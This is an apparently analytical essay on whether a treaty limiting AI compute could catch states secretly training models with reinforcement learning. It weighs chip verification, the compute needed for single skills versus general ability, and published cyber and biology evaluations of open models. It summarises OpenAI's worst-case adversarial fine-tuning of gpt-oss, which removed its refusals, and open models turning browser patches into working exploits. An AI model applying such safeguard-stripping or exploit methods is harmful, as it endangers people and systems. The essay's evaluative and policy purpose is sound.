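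Location checks would then confirm that a registered chip stays where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. If thousands of chips stopped replying at about the same time, inspectors would know something was wrong even before they knew where the chips had gone.

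Today's chips don't have this function, and Rahman says manufacturers can't add it to chips that lack suitable firmware. Inspectors would therefore have to find and count the existing stock by other means for years after a treaty took effect. Their job would be easier if RL required a state to hide 35,000 chips from that count instead of 120, but even 35,000 is only about a thirtieth of the million or so chips that might remain unaccounted for.

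## Whether a violation needs frontier-level general ability or only one skill

A state may have to hide 120 chips or 35,000, depending largely on what it wants the model to do. People who disagree about heavier RL often have different violations in mind, most of which serve one of three goals.

If a state wants only one skill, such as finding flaws in software, it needs only RL in that field or training examples from a model that already has it. The state can ignore any damage to the model's other abilities because it still has the original model for other work.

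The state may want a model as good as the best permitted one. Anyone can download the best open model, so this goal only makes sense if the treaty lets companies keep running better closed models. To catch up, the state needs to run RL in many fields or train on a large number of answers copied from a closed model.

The state may instead want a general lead over every monitored developer. Copying other models stops helping once the state has caught up, because there is no teacher model for abilities that no other model has. The state then needs to run its own RL in many fields, on a larger scale or with better methods than the leaders used, and perhaps needs a better base model too.

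Most of the evidence for low-compute post-training recipes concerns single skills, but the argument that heavier RL spending will expose cheaters is about states that want to match or beat frontier models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most direct experiment on dangerous skills dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not stop anyone from training the published model to do harm, so it first trained the model that way itself to find out how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for biology and cybersecurity. The paper assumes an adversary with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time. At $2 per H100-hour and 10% utilisation, $1 million buys about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly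 twice MIRI's limit for post-training.

In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the four internal tests, by one point. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

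In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no measurable difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking contests, within the margin of error, and remained behind o3. In simulated networks, which required a model to carry out a whole attack, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than a lack of security knowledge. A single skill can therefore depend on general ability that narrow training doesn't supply.

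On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

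OpenAI did not give the other open models the same training, so it probably underestimated the worst those models could do. It was also testing its own product, though it invited outside reviewers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the methods, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR notes that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for "High", and that the review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. A state is likely to have more money, time and specialists, so the study gives only a rough lower bound on what a state could achieve.

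### Stronger open models since then

The results were soon out of date. Epoch AI puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and o3 at 147.3 on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Less than nine months after gpt-oss came out, a state could download a model that was probably better overall than o3, without training anything.

Open models have also improved at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from seven months earlier.

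UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
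| Flaws (out of 41) turned into full control of the target program | not given | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so this result does not carry over to a well-defended company. It is still a large change from a year earlier, when no model got through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided, although the two sets of networks are not directly comparable.

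Neither institute gave the models extra training, so these tests don't show how much capability a state could add by training them further. The gains may be larger than for gpt-oss, which failed mainly because its general skills were weak. The newer models can already work through much longer tasks.

For some purposes a state may not need to train at all. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. If a permitted model already has a dangerous skill, limits on training cannot prevent a state from using it, however much RL costs.

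Skills that depend on specialised knowledge may be harder to add. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Some developers therefore try to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. In several studies, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but in gpt-oss it had no clear effect. Where filtering works, a state would have to put the knowledge back with further pretraining, because RL mostly improves how a model uses what it knows.

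### How far narrow training carries over

A state that wants more than one skill would save a lot of compute if RL in one field also improved a model in others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after RL, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge of subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields that the RL covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

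Results varied widely around these averages. One model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields their RL covered. The models also came from different developers, who used different methods and data.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained three copies, each on 40,000 problems from one field. None of the copies improved significantly outside its own field. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two fields combined. It got better at programming, which requires similar step-by-step reasoning, but worse on knowledge questions. The gap between gains inside and outside the field widened during training, then levelled off.

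Narrow RL can do more damage to a model that works as an agent. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in one simulated setting at a time and tested it in others. RL on household tasks raised its success rate on those tasks by 47 points but lowered its success rate at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%.

The loss was smaller when Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that included shopping. Its success rate on shopping then fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%. But the examples did not include a box-pushing puzzle, where the fine-tuned version's success rate fell from 14.1% to 9.8% while the other version's held steady. A developer can therefore protect chosen skills with little effort, but has to know in advance which ones it will need.

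Training on several fields together also helps. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights kept its gains in mathematics when its RL also included ordinary conversation, and got most of the available gains in conversation too. *CARE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for reducing conflicts between fields, describes a broader shift from RL in single fields to RL across many.

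All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones a state would choose, so the exact losses may not carry over. If the pattern does, general ability requires RL in each important field. Xiaomi's coding specialist took at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP of RL, by the high guess given earlier. Ten such specialists would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times MIRI's limit, but a small cluster of 350 H100s could supply that in 100 days at 10% utilisation. The total becomes conspicuous only if each field needs far more RL than Xiaomi used, which Cursor's experience with coding suggests may be the case at the frontier.

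### The gap between open and closed models

A state that wants parity has to close the gap between the best open model and the best closed one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had measured a lag of three months, or about 7 points, so the gap had changed little.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

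Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that any single number also obscures which abilities open models cover. In UK AISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on long attacks. A state that wants a model for long, independent work may therefore be further behind than the average suggests.

DeepSeek's experience shows that further training can bring gains of about this size. On an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI scored the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at 136.5 and its descendant V3.2, that December, at 144.6. Some of the 8-point gain may have come from changes other than post-training, and DeepSeek had a team of experts who knew the model well.

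### A frozen or a moving frontier

Whether an 8-point gain matters depends on how much other developers improve in the meantime. When DeepSeek released the March version of V3, the best closed model on the index was OpenAI's o1, at 142.3. By December it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. DeepSeek gained 8 points over that period, but its gap to the best closed model grew from 6 points to 9. If closed developers had released nothing better after March, the same gain would have put DeepSeek 2 points ahead.

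A treaty like MIRI's draft would stop lawful developers from advancing their models. A state that began 8 points behind could therefore catch up by gaining 8 points, and lawful developers could not respond if it improved further. The state could also spread the work over several years.

Under a treaty that lets development continue within limits, the frontier would keep advancing while a state trained in secret. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose by about a point a month. At that pace, a state that started 8 points behind and took eight months to gain 8 points would still be 8 points behind. It would also have less reason to cheat if developers kept publishing strong models. Between gpt-oss and Kimi K2.6, published models improved by nearly 11 points, a gain available to anyone who waited.

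A rough calculation shows what this does to the compute that a state needs. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 6.5 points more than o1, with about ten times as much RL. Suppose that every tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 6.5 points, and that the state starts from a model like V3.2, whose post-training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. To gain a given number of points, the state then needs about

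3 × 10^23 × 10^(points / 6.5) FLOP

The table compares the results with two examples of single skills. The chip counts assume 100 days at 10% utilisation, without experiments.

| Target | Compute | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One skill at a fixed level (Xiaomi's coding specialist) | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 35 |
| One skill, level with the newest closed models (Composer 2.5) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 35,000 |
| General parity after a freeze (8 points) | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 6,000 |
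| An 8-point general lead after a freeze (16 points) | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |
| General parity after eight more months of progress (16 points) | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |

The figures for general ability are very uncertain. Cursor appears to have used more compute for coding alone than the table gives for general parity, which suggests that 6.5 points per tenfold increase is too optimistic for today's long tasks. But a state could reach parity with less compute by copying a closed model's answers, and better methods would lower every figure.

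Even so, the range is wide enough to explain much of the disagreement. A state that wants one skill at a fixed level may need only a few dozen chips, which inspectors have little chance of finding from outside. A decisive lead in general ability may need around 100,000 chips, and a facility that size would be hard to hide.

A freeze affects single skills differently depending on whether someone is defending against them. In biology, whether a model gives enough help to cause harm doesn't depend on what other models can do. In hacking, it matters more how the attacker's model compares with the defenders'. UK AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. If development stopped, defenders would keep the models they had, but a state that secretly trained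 a slightly better one could find flaws that the defenders' models had missed.
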